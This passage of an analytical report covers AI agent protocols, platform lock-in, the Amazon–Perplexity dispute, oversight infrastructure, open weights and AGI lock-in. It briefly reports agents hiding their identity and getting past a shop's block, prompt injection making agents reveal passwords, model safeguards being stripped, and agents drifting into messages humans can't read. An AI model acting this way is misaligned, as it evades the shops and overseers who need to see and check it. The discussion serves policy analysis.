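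Moving the protocols to a foundation makes it harder for Anthropic or Google to rewrite the rules alone. Marro and Torr (2026), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, still worry that standards from single companies could fragment or lock people in. They recommend building adapters into agent software so that people can change protocols without changing agents. Adapters would help the family keep its agent if shops moved to a new protocol, but they wouldn't help the family take its memory out of Muse.

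### Why a common protocol is hard to repair

A widely used protocol can be hard to abandon even if it is insecure. As Chan and colleagues explain, whoever leaves first loses traffic and may benefit only after enough others follow. Their example is the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which internet networks use to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. Engineers designed it in 1989 with no way for networks to verify that information. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally announced itself to the rest of the world as the route to YouTube. Other networks accepted the announcement, and YouTube went down worldwide.

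Engineers have since produced two main fixes. In the first, the owner of a block of addresses signs a record of which network may announce them, and other networks can reject announcements that don't match. Engineers published the core standards in 2012, and by May 2024 such records covered just over half of the routes for IPv4, the older type of internet address. Adoption has been slow, but this fix does some good before everyone adopts it, because a few large carriers that reject false routes protect the many smaller networks that connect through them.

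The second fix, BGPsec, has been a standard since 2017, but hardly any networks use it. It requires every network along a route to sign its own step, so the route loses full protection if even one network doesn't sign. If half of all networks signed, and they were spread at random, a route across four networks would be fully protected only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Even if 90% signed, the figure would be about 66%. A network that pays for the upgrade early therefore gets almost no benefit.

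The same difference is likely to matter for agents. A supermarket that starts checking whether a family authorised an order benefits at once, whatever other shops do. But an order may pass from the family's agent to a meal planner, then to the supermarket and a courier. If the courier needs proof that the family approved the order, all four have to support the same method of passing that proof on.

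A protocol is easier to fix when it is new. The first version of MCP had no standard way for a server on the internet to check who was calling it. A revision in March 2025, four months after the release, added one but left it optional. The same change would be much harder to make today, with thousands of servers running.

The risk of lock-in is greater where agents are built into equipment. Morabito and Tatipamula (2026), in *The Internet of Physical AI Agents*, warn of "agentic ossification", in which companies fix the rules for identity, communication and safety before anyone understands their long-term effects. AI models change within weeks, while robots, vehicles and medical devices stay in service for years or decades, and their owners may need new safety certificates after an upgrade. Morabito and Tatipamula do not measure how often ossification happens. Their warning applies more to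 a kitchen appliance with a built-in agent than to an agent on a laptop, whose owner can install a new version overnight.

Standardising agent protocols too early could be harmful, as could leaving each company to its own system. QUIC, a method of sending data that Google developed, needed years of work and a significant redesign before it became a general internet standard. That delay gave other engineers time to change it. If shops settle on the first agent protocol that works, engineers will not have the same chance to change it.

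### Portable skills and private memories

In December 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the document software company Notion published an open letter called *Interoperable Context*. They promise to expand support for standards that let customers move their documents, instructions and skills from one agent to another. Skills are reusable directions for a type of task, such as preparing a monthly report. With such standards, a software team could try a new coding agent that already had the team's instructions for working with its code, and a support team could run several agents from one knowledge base.

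The promise has no deadline, and Meta, Google and Anthropic are not among the four companies. It also has an important exception for memories, conversation histories and personalisation, which the companies think users and platforms may reasonably expect to stay private "within an agent or host platform".

There are decent reasons for some privacy. An agent's memory may include a child's illness or a neighbour's door code, and a family could hand all of it to a badly secured competitor without thinking. But "private" can mean that no other company may read the memory unless the family agrees, which protects the family. It can also mean that the family can't move the memory even if it wants to, which protects the company from losing a customer. The letter doesn't distinguish between these meanings.

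For a household, the exception could add more work than the promise saves. In the earlier example, a family leaving its dot after two years spent ten and a half hours on the move, including five setting up 20 recurring tasks again. If the tasks moved as portable instructions and each needed only five minutes of checking, the family would save more than three hours. But if the company also stopped exporting conversations, the family would save the hour spent exporting them but would have to repeat all 70 past corrections instead of 20, which would take seven hours instead of two. The whole move would then take a little over eleven hours, longer than it took without a standard.

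Businesses would gain more, since much of what their agents need is already in manuals and databases. That may be why the letter's examples are mostly about teams at work.

European data-protection law gives people a right to a machine-readable copy of their personal data, so a company could not simply refuse to export a European family's conversations. Regulators read this right as covering what people provide and what a service records about their activity, but not what a company infers. An agent's inference that the family never cooks on Thursdays would probably fall outside it.

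### Agents as translators

Marro and Torr think that agents will weaken lock-in even if companies never agree on standards. They argue that a language model can work out how the fields in one company's data correspond to those in another's and write the code to convert them, which used to take engineers weeks. An agent can also operate a website through the same buttons and forms that people use. A company that refuses to offer a connection for software still has to give customers access to its site, and an agent can use that access.

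They support the second part with results from WebArena, a test in which agents complete tasks on realistic websites. The best score rose from about 9% in 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78%. If any two services can exchange data this way, people can use several at once and leave any of them without losing much.

This could reduce the effect of the exception in the *Interoperable Context* letter. Marro and Torr don't discuss this possibility, but an agent that can use any website can presumably use another agent's chat window. A family's new agent could ask the old one about allergies, brands and school holidays, and record the answers. It might get most of the old agent's memory that way, unless the old agent's maker forbade it or the old agent left out something it had inferred.

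Marro and Torr acknowledge several risks. An attacker can use prompt injection on a web page to make an agent reveal a password. An agent can also make unnoticed mistakes, such as leaving out an allergy when it converts a shopping list from one format to another. When a website changes its layout, a translation that used to work may fail. Websites can also use countermeasures. The internet company Cloudflare already sends suspected AI crawlers through a maze of meaningless pages to waste their resources.

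They treat these as engineering and governance problems rather than reasons to give up. That seems right for translation errors, because a family can check a converted list before relying on it. Prompt injection is harder to dismiss, because companies can defend against it better than most families can. So the more dangerous the web becomes for agents, the more people will choose fleets.

Marro and Torr also concede that lock-in may move from services to agents. If millions of people reach every shop through one company's agent, they can change shops easily, but the shops have to deal with that company and may pay it for favourable treatment. Translation does more to free people from a particular shop than from a particular agent. It also reduces the pressure for a common standard, much as hoists let American railways keep tracks of different gauges.

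### Amazon against Perplexity

The dispute over Perplexity's Comet has tested whether a shop can keep agents out. Comet is a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. In its complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon says that it put up a technical barrier against the assistant on 19 August 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version that got through. If that is accurate, it supports Marro and Torr's claim that technology alone won't stop a determined agent.

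Amazon (2025) then turned to the law, objecting in a letter of October 2025 that Comet hid its identity, that Perplexity claimed broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security, and that customers got worse service. It said, for instance, that Comet didn't offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way. Perplexity replied that passwords stayed on users' own computers and that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads", as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Amazon's security concerns may be sincere, but it also had commercial reasons to keep Comet out, because it earns money from sponsored products, which an agent can ignore, and is developing its own shopping assistants.

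Amazon sued in November, and on 9 March 2026 a federal court in California ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western United States, cancelled that order. On 10 September it refused to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The main issue was who accesses Amazon's computers when an agent shops there. The federal law against hacking applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Comet runs on the user's own machine. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that its assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the assistant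 was a tool and that it was the user who accessed Amazon's site. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and thought that a ban would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost).

The ruling concerns only a temporary order and two anti-hacking laws, one federal and one Californian. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that a company might still be liable if it had more control over its agent or if its own servers contacted the website directly.

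That distinction could affect which deployment architecture succeeds. An OpenClaw agent on a home computer reaches Amazon from the family's own machine, as Comet does, so the court's reasoning should protect its developers at least as well. Muse and Dots run in a company's data centre, so they are closer to the cases the judges left open. An OpenClaw agent on a rented server is in between. If other courts follow the Ninth Circuit, the law on hacking will favour agents that run on people's own devices, although no legislator chose that result.

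Amazon can still regulate access through the terms of service its users accept. The judges confirmed this in a footnote to the ruling, quoted by Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, in comments added to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). Goldman asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users. If the user is the one who enters the site, the user may also be the one who breaks its terms. Amazon is unlikely to sue individual shoppers, but it could close their accounts, and most people would stop using an agent to keep their access to Amazon.

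Amazon relied on those terms when it blocked Muse on 20 September 2026. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that using an unauthorised agent broke the conditions they had agreed to. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had refused a request to remove Amazon from Muse. The next day Amazon filed a new version of its complaint against Perplexity, accusing it of making a claim to the appeals court that was contradicted by data from its own servers. The August ruling depended on the evidence then available about how Comet works, so new evidence could change the outcome.

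Amazon argues that shopping agents, like food delivery apps, should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. The demand for openness is reasonable, since a shop that can't recognise agents can't investigate fraud by them. But an agent that identifies itself is easy to block. As long as a shop may refuse any agent for any reason, agents have an incentive to hide what they are, and when they do, the shop loses information it needs for security.

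### WhatsApp and the Digital Markets Act

European authorities have intervened quickly. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would bar general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp's business tools, saying they strained systems designed for other purposes. In December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the rule before it applied to assistants already on the service. The European Commission later imposed its own interim measures. Such measures keep a market open during an investigation but don't settle whether Meta broke the law.

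The authorities used general competition law, which requires them to investigate a dominant company's conduct case by case. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) instead sets duties in advance for very large platforms that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers". For instance, the biggest messaging services have to connect with smaller ones, but that duty covers messages between people and doesn't entitle AI assistants to operate inside WhatsApp.

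The DMA also requires gatekeepers to let users, or companies acting for them, transfer their data elsewhere continuously and in real time. The Act lists virtual assistants among the services that the Commission can designate, so the Commission could probably apply this duty to a widely used agent. A European family could then keep a current copy of its agent's records with a competitor and switch in a day. It is uncertain whether that copy would include what the agent had inferred.

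In their reports on the DMA, CERRE and ICLE disagree mainly about how long such rules will remain useful. ICLE objects that AI may soon make the Act's focus on Big Tech outdated. That objection would be stronger if the new agents had come mostly from newcomers, but Meta, Google and Microsoft are among the leading suppliers. In the WhatsApp case, an established platform also used its position against newcomers, which is the kind of conduct CERRE expects the DMA to prevent.

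ICLE's concern is stronger over a period of decades. Rules that name today's phone systems and messaging apps could miss whatever replaces them, and large companies can usually afford to comply more easily than small ones. Periodic review of which services count as gatekeepers would help more with outdated rules than with the burden on small companies.

### Who should decide whether an agent may act

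While courts have asked who is responsible for an agent's visit to a website, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should decide whether to allow it. They define a delegation right as a user's authority to let an automated proxy do what the user may already do by hand in an account. The agent acts in the user's name and within the user's own permissions, and the user can withdraw the authority at any time. For example, a delegation right would let a family's agent buy milk through the family's supermarket account, but not copy the supermarket's customer database.

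Zhang and Xu compare three arrangements. In the first, the platform may refuse any agent. In the second, the user decides. In the third, which they call certified delegation, the platform has to accept agents that meet a published standard for security, record-keeping and limits on traffic, and may refuse all others.

In their model, a user, an agent company and a platform all invest before they know how they will divide the gains. They then divide the gains according to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join. The figures below illustrate the argument and don't come from the paper.

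Suppose an agent company can spend 40 units to make its agent work well with one shop, and that the user, the company and the shop would then create 100 units of value together. If the shop can refuse the agent, all three must take part to create that value, so each gets a third of it. The agent company foresees that it would spend 40 units to receive about 33, so it doesn't make the investment. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

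If the user decides instead, the user and the agent company can get some of the value without the shop's cooperation, say 80 units. The Shapley value then gives them about 47 each and the shop about 7, so the agent company goes ahead. But suppose the agent also does 25 units of harm to the shop's other customers, perhaps by slowing the site or exposing their data, and safeguards that cost 5 would prevent it. The company doesn't bear the harm, so it skips the safeguards to save the 5, unless certification makes them a condition of access.

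| Who decides | Agent company's share | Agent company's spending | Harm to others | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop | 33 | 0, because it doesn't start | 0 | 0 |
| The user | 47 | 40 | 25 | 35 |
| The shop, unless the agent has a certificate | 47 | 45 | 0 | 55 |

Zhang and Xu reach the same ranking in their simulations, where certification wastes less value than either of the other arrangements. They stress that the simulations illustrate the mechanism and don't estimate the effects in any real dispute. User control does better where most of the value comes from the agent and the user's effort in setting it up, while platform control does better where an agent could expose other people or damage a shared system. By that reasoning, a family's agent has a stronger claim to enter a shop than to read a WhatsApp group chat, where the other members haven't agreed to its presence.

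In the example, user control cuts the shop's share from 33 to 7, so the shop has less reason to improve its checkout and delivery service. It might respond by charging for access. Marro and Torr accept that platforms have to recover their costs and suggest that agents respect published fees and limits on use. A fee that every agent pays would be much less of a barrier than a private deal between Amazon and Meta.

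Certification also depends heavily on who writes the standard and what it costs to meet. If the safeguards in the example cost 10 units instead of 5, the agent company would spend 50 to receive 47, the same result as if the shop had refused. A shop with influence over the standard could cause this deliberately.

The cost of certification would also fall unevenly. Meta could certify Muse once and spread the expense over millions of customers. A family that runs OpenClaw would have to rely on the project's foundation to certify each release. Being able to edit the code is much of the reason to own an agent, but doing so could cause the family to lose the certificate.

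## Oversight that is hard to add later or hard to remove

A certificate helps a shop only if the agent at the checkout is the one that was certified, and if someone is accountable when it still goes wrong. Chan and colleagues use the term "agent infrastructure" for the shared systems outside agents that would address such problems. They compare training an agent to behave well to teaching people to drive, and infrastructure to traffic lights and emergency lanes, which make roads safer however well people drive.

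### Identity, control and repair

The first function of this infrastructure is attribution, which ties an agent's actions to someone responsible. An agent could carry an identifier that links it to a person or company, as a number plate links a car to its keeper. An intermediary could keep the identity private and release it only for legal action, or confirm only that a real person is behind the agent. The identifier has to refer to one running copy of the agent, because two copies of the same software can have different users, tools and memories. A certificate could then state what data that copy collects and how much it may do without approval.

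The second function is to shape how agents deal with others. For example, an oversight layer lets a person step in before an action takes effect, so a family could require its agent to wait for approval on any order over £100. The third is to detect and remedy harm. A supermarket could file an incident report about an agent that ordered 400 pints of milk, and a rollback could cancel the order. Rollbacks can't undo some harms, such as an agent giving someone's address to a stranger.

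Companies have built parts of this since Chan and colleagues wrote in 2025. Agents can use A2A's cards to describe themselves to one another, though a card need not identify the person an agent works for. Payment card companies have schemes that are meant to help shops recognise legitimate agents. Muse and Dots ask for approval before a purchase, which is a simple oversight layer. Since January 2026, a California law has required developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state. The law is aimed at catastrophes, so a thousand mistaken grocery orders would fall far below its threshold.

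Chan and colleagues point out that some of these tools work even if few people adopt them. A family, for example, can add an approval step in 2036 as easily as it can today. Identifiers are useful only if other parties recognise them, so adding them late may be as hard as an internet upgrade that every network along a route has to install. By 2036, shops might have millions of unidentified agents as customers, and the first shop to demand identification would lose orders to the others. A shop as large as Amazon could probably demand it anyway, but it would then have a strong influence on what the identifier reveals.

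### When other people's agents are involved

The safeguards an organisation can apply on its own depend on who controls the agents its own agents interact with. Reid and colleagues find that it can apply fewer as the common authority over the agents weakens. For example, if a supermarket's stock agent gives orders only to the supermarket's delivery agent, the supermarket can read both agents' records, change either agent and shut both down. It can also add new safeguards later without asking anyone.

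Suppose the supermarket then joins a marketplace where fifty suppliers each bring an agent. The marketplace's rules may allow it to suspend an agent that cheats, but the supermarket can inspect a supplier's agent only if the agreement says so. Reid and colleagues expect new failures in such a setting because the members' interests differ. For example, a supplier whose agent caused a loss has a reason to withhold the records. To add a safeguard at this stage, the supermarket would have to renegotiate with the other members.

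On the open internet, the supermarket may deal with a courier's agent it knows nothing about. The supermarket can cap what its own agent spends or tell it to refuse unidentified agents. Beyond that, it depends on public infrastructure and on what many other organisations decide. Failures can also spread through a population of agents. Reid and colleagues identify gaps that neither single organisations nor voluntary groups can close, and leave it to governments to decide whether to step in.

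They also warn that some oversight methods rely on features of current models that may not last. People can usually read the messages agents send one another today, but agents might drift into a shorthand that no human can follow. A rule requiring companies to keep those messages could then survive for decades after the messages stopped being useful.

The table compares the three deployment architectures on four questions about oversight.

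| | Personally owned agent | Fleet-operated agent | Centrally coordinated agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see what it does? | The owner, and the model's provider for any text the agent sends it | The operator, and the user through whatever log the operator provides | The coordinator, for dealings that pass through the shared system |
| Who can trace who is responsible? | The owner; outsiders need an identifier or an account name | The operator, from its customer records | The coordinator, if its register links each agent to a person or company |
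| Who can correct it? | The owner, who may have to install the developers' fix | The operator, for every customer at once | The coordinator can change the shared rules, but whoever runs each agent has to fix it |
| Who can stop it? | The owner; shops can refuse to deal with it | The operator, or a government that orders the operator to act | The coordinator can exclude it, though it may keep running elsewhere |

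Fleets are the easiest to correct and stop, as Waymo's recalls showed, but their size can overwhelm the people watching them. Suppose a company runs 10 million agents that each take five actions a day, and automatic checks flag one action in a thousand, or 50,000 a day. At one minute per case, a reviewer can check 480 in an eight-hour shift, so the company needs more than 100 reviewers on duty every day. A family overseeing its own agent has only five actions a day to check, although many families would soon stop checking.

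### Published weights cannot be recalled

The fullest form of personal ownership requires a model the family can download. Such a model is called open-weight because its developer has published its weights, the numerical values set during training. Once people have copied the weights, the developer can't get them back.

In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that open-weight models are hard to monitor and hard to apply guardrails to, and that nobody can withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous. In his most serious example, a capable model might help an attacker quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to organise.

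Building safeguards into a model before release may not help much. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) reported that people can strip the safeguards from the newest model by Zhipu, a Chinese company, with a few thousand dollars of computing. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the model then refused between 3% and 6% of requests, down from about 95%.

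The main defence of open models is an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia, Google, Meta, OpenAI and many other companies also signed. It concedes that developers can't control weights once they release them and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But it argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. It also argues that open models let many more people look for faults and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. Nvidia added that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems", as quoted in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

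Nvidia is right about that, since agents running on closed models have also caused serious security incidents. But a company can repair or withdraw a closed model afterwards, unlike an open one. Amodei agrees with the letter that open weights increase competition and give customers more control, but doubts that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or software that people use with open ones.

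The model file may last for decades, but how long it stays dangerous depends on what the model can do. A model that finds flaws in today's software becomes less useful to attackers as people fix those flaws. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen would stay dangerous for much longer. This is a good reason to test models for particular abilities before release, as Amodei proposes for both open and closed models. Amodei opposes banning American businesses from using open models, because the people most likely to misuse them are not legitimate businesses.

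The same permanence also protects users. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) notes that a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer changes the terms for newer versions. The same is true for a family that keeps its agent's model on its own computer.

### How long it would take to remove Chinese models

The two committees' Republican chairs released the House report on 20 November 2026. It concerns whether American companies could stop using Chinese open-weight models once they depend on them. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the report's warning that removing the models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

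The estimate of years comes from other technologies. In 2012 another House committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs also cite Chinese drones made by DJI. Both cases show how a cheap product can spread faster than governments respond. But replacing a model doesn't require sending someone up a tower, as replacing a radio does.

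The report's own evidence about AI suggests a shorter time. Its foreword says that replacing products derived from a Chinese model "can take months of work". The food delivery company DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that one model, embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months to replace, but that it could replace the models in most other uses almost immediately. DoorDash had an interest in seeming able to switch. Still, its estimates fit the evidence from software developers, who change models easily when they keep their own records.

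The chairs have a stronger argument about tracing, since companies can't replace a model if they don't know they have it. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the public learned of this only because an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model. Airbnb uses Chinese models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, but neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures would not show either company's use of these models.

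The chairs therefore propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The list is easy to start when a product is new. After ten years, a model might have passed through several companies under different names, and its history might be impossible to reconstruct. Removing the model could then take years, even if each replacement took only months.

Companies could also come to depend on access to later versions. According to the report, some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Neither change would disable copies companies already have. Either would hurt them most if they had no good alternative, and the best American open-weight model came tenth in a ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese ones.

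The investigation's politics are easy to see. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) was announced under a headline that accused China of trying to get American companies "addicted". Some of its evidence came from classified briefings that outsiders can't check, and the three companies were chosen as illustrations. Months earlier, Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) had quoted experts who called the inquiry politically driven. Global Times is a Chinese state-run newspaper with politics of its own, and neither side's motives are evidence of how long it takes to replace a model.

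The open letter came out four months before the report, but it answers the general argument. The letter, which DoorDash signed, warns against "premature restrictions on open models" and says that open weights protect customers from being locked into one provider. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, pointed out that the letter doesn't mention China. CNAS argues against both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. The chairs' main restrictions are narrower than their rhetoric. These restrictions would bar the models from federal work and high-risk infrastructure, but not from the whole economy.

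### Coordinating agents by price or by command

Central control over agents raises the opposite worry, that people may be unable to remove it later. One argument for central control is that it could manage congestion, such as the rush for Saturday delivery slots. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, suggests that markets could manage much of this congestion instead. In one of its examples, two people's agents want the same holiday accommodation. One agent gives way in return for a payment in a currency made for agents, which it can spend on something its user cares about more. Similarly, a family that could easily take a Sunday delivery might accept a payment from one that needs Saturday.

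Research on traffic gives some idea of how much a central controller could add. Suppose drivers choose between a wide road that always takes an hour and a narrow one that takes an hour if everybody uses it, half an hour if half of them do, and so on. The narrow road is never slower, so everybody takes it and spends an hour driving. A controller who sent half the drivers each way would cut the average to 45 minutes.

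Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that on any road network where delays rise in a straight line with traffic, drivers who each choose their own fastest route spend at most a third more time in total than they would under the best possible plan. The result assumes that each driver is a tiny part of the traffic. The limit doesn't hold when delays rise steeply as a road fills up. If the time on the narrow road rose with the tenth power of the share of drivers using it, trips would average 17 minutes under the best plan and an hour if drivers chose their own routes.

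Even then, nobody has to direct the drivers. In the first example, a toll on the narrow road worth half an hour of a driver's time would also divide the traffic equally. But the toll takes everything the drivers would have gained, so they benefit only if the collector returns the money to them. A delivery scheduler that charged for busy slots could likewise reduce congestion and leave families no better off.

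Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that more capable agents negotiate better deals, so in a market among agents, families with weaker ones might keep losing the slots they want. The researchers also fear a repeat of the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading made American share prices suddenly collapse. Agents can act too fast for people to supervise each decision, so the researchers want to set up barriers in advance that keep such a crash from spreading to the rest of the economy. How well those barriers work depends on what everybody's agents do, so no single company controls it. Adding them later would require many companies to act together.

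### Who can stop everyone's agents

Stock exchanges already have a central power to stop trading. In the United States, if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, trading normally halts for 15 minutes. The trigger is public beforehand, and the halt ends without an official's approval. A similar rule for agents could stop a runaway market without giving anyone much lasting power.

The American government used a much broader power on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers and asking Amazon's cloud service to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Customers could switch to Anthropic's other models, which kept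 working.

The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 law on export controls as the probable basis. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about computer chips, but an order this broad was unprecedented because it covered foreign nationals everywhere, even inside the United States.

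The government was concerned that users could get around the models' safety controls. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency had raised the issue. If they were right, it was sensible to stop access first and investigate later, because each day of delay could have let more people misuse the models. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. Outsiders could not judge who was right without seeing the reasons. Some suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic because the two were already fighting over military uses of AI, but the secrecy makes that hard to check too.

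The Commerce Department withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce". This is the best evidence that such powers can be reversed, because a company under a sweeping order soon got its models back. But the government withdrew only that order and kept the power to issue another.

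The next order might also be easier to carry out. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies may need controls on any internal tool or autonomous agent that sends data to a restricted model. Once companies have built checks on who is using each agent, a government could cut off particular groups of people without disrupting everyone else. With fewer people affected, there would be much less pressure to withdraw the order.

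Even an expiry date may not end an oversight power. American law ends a national emergency after a year unless the president renews it, yet presidents have kept renewing the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. A power to watch or stop everyone's agents could also last, since there will always be some new threat to justify it. Its holder might also learn from the agents' records who was organising against them. The holder would be even harder to remove if AI systems enforced their rules.

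Published weights limit this power. A family whose agent ran on a downloaded model would have noticed nothing on 12 June, and no order to the model's developer could have switched that agent off. The same would be true of a criminal's agent, so a government can't reliably stop dangerous models if families can reliably keep theirs. A downloaded model also wouldn't help a family whose agent had been removed from the shops' register.

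## Whether advanced AI would lengthen or shorten lock-in

A government that wants to control everyone's agents today still needs people to carry out its orders, and people quit, retire and change their minds. Some researchers think more advanced AI will remove this dependence on people and let an institution keep its power and goals indefinitely. Others expect AI to change the world so fast that few early arrangements will survive. Both sides rely on conditional arguments and forecasts, because nobody has observed an institution run by such AI for even a year. Their evidence is therefore weaker than that from railways or even robotaxis.

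### How an institution could last for a million years

*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. The full argument, which the research organisation Forethought released in 2023, rests on three premises.

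The first premise is that an institution can preserve its goals exactly. A written constitution can survive word for word while people lose track of what its drafters meant. With AGI, an institution could also preserve a mind that understood the rules, and start a fresh copy whenever a new question arose. Digital error correction would keep the copies identical, and storing them in many places would protect them from accidents. This is already partly possible. A family that downloads a model and looks after the file will have the same model in thirty years, though people may no longer want to use it.

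Next, AI has to carry out the goals faithfully. Nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI system exactly the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think this institution would face an easier version of the problem, because human-level AI would be enough and an institution without rivals could use slow, expensive methods. An AI system that keeps learning might also drift away from its original goals. To prevent this, the institution could reset its systems often, have fresh copies supervise more experienced ones, and take majority votes among copies with different histories. The institution could also keep its systems from considering arguments that tend to change their values or, in the extreme case, halt philosophical and technological progress altogether.

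The last premise is that the institution could prevent disruption, provided it already had uncontested military and economic power. Copies spread around the world would survive almost any natural disaster. The institution could also watch everybody. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain, so constant surveillance would have cost nearly $90,000 per person a year. The price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, so ten years later the same surveillance would cost between $300 and $15,000. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that an institution would need to watch everyone constantly.

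They consider the premises about preservation and disruption solid, but are less sure about faithful execution because they can't identify every possible source of drift. They also stress that they mostly discuss what is feasible, and say little about how likely it is. But the premise about disruption is solid only for an institution that already dominates the world, which is the biggest assumption in the argument for anyone asking about AI agents.

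### A different meaning of lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues say a feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if an informed observer would have been notably uncertain beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less uncertain afterwards. Human extinction is one of their examples. Economists use the term for a situation that persists because each person would lose by being the only one to leave.

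The two definitions can give different answers. If shops hated a payment scheme but couldn't escape it for forty years, economists would call that lock-in, but it would hardly interest Finnveden and colleagues. They are mainly concerned with a narrowing of the values held by everyone powerful that lasts for at least millions of years. If a regime could design its citizens to love it, their values would be locked in by Finnveden and colleagues' definition even if leaving were easy, because nobody would want to leave.

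AI might also lock people into arrangements that they would all gain from changing, even after paying the costs of the change. Both David and his critics doubted that such lock-in would last long, but this assumes that people are free to renegotiate. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that advanced AI could make agreements binding indefinitely, "even if both parties came to regret them". If a card company and a group of supermarkets gave an AI system the power to enforce their contract but no authority to release them from it, they could all want to leave and be unable to. It is hard to see why they would sign such a contract, though, since an ordinary one can bind each side and still let them change it together.

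### Persistent path-dependence

The philosopher William MacAskill finds "lock-in" an awkward term and prefers "persistent path-dependence". In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he uses this for effects that could easily not have happened, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably change how good we should expect the future to be.

In the past, rulers died, could not choose their successors' values, and lost power to invaders, rebels or new inventions. MacAskill thinks AI could remove most of these limits. Leaders might run their institutions with AGI, live indefinitely, or design the beings that come after them. A single dominant power, or defences much stronger than any attack, could keep outsiders from interfering. His argument that such effects would last is more developed than his argument that anyone could predict whether they would be good.

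MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI taking power from humans. This figure is his own judgement, not the result of a model. If the future were equally likely to be wonderful or worthless, cutting the variance by a third would be like changing those odds to 79% against 21%, in either direction.

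A ruler would not need all of this technology at the start. If a world government were secure for 10 years, it might use that time to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The name comes from the idea that people could live indefinitely once medicine extended their life expectancy faster than they aged.

Whether such a process could continue forever depends on how quickly the risk falls. In the illustration below, a government can lose power only at the end of each term, and its first term lasts 10 years.

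| | Still in power after 100 years | After 1,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every term lasts 10 years and ends with a 10% risk | 35% | Almost 0 | 0 |
| Each term is twice as long as the last, and the risk stays at 10% | 73% | 53% | 0 |
| Each term is twice as long as the last, and the risk halves each time | 83% | 82% | 81% |

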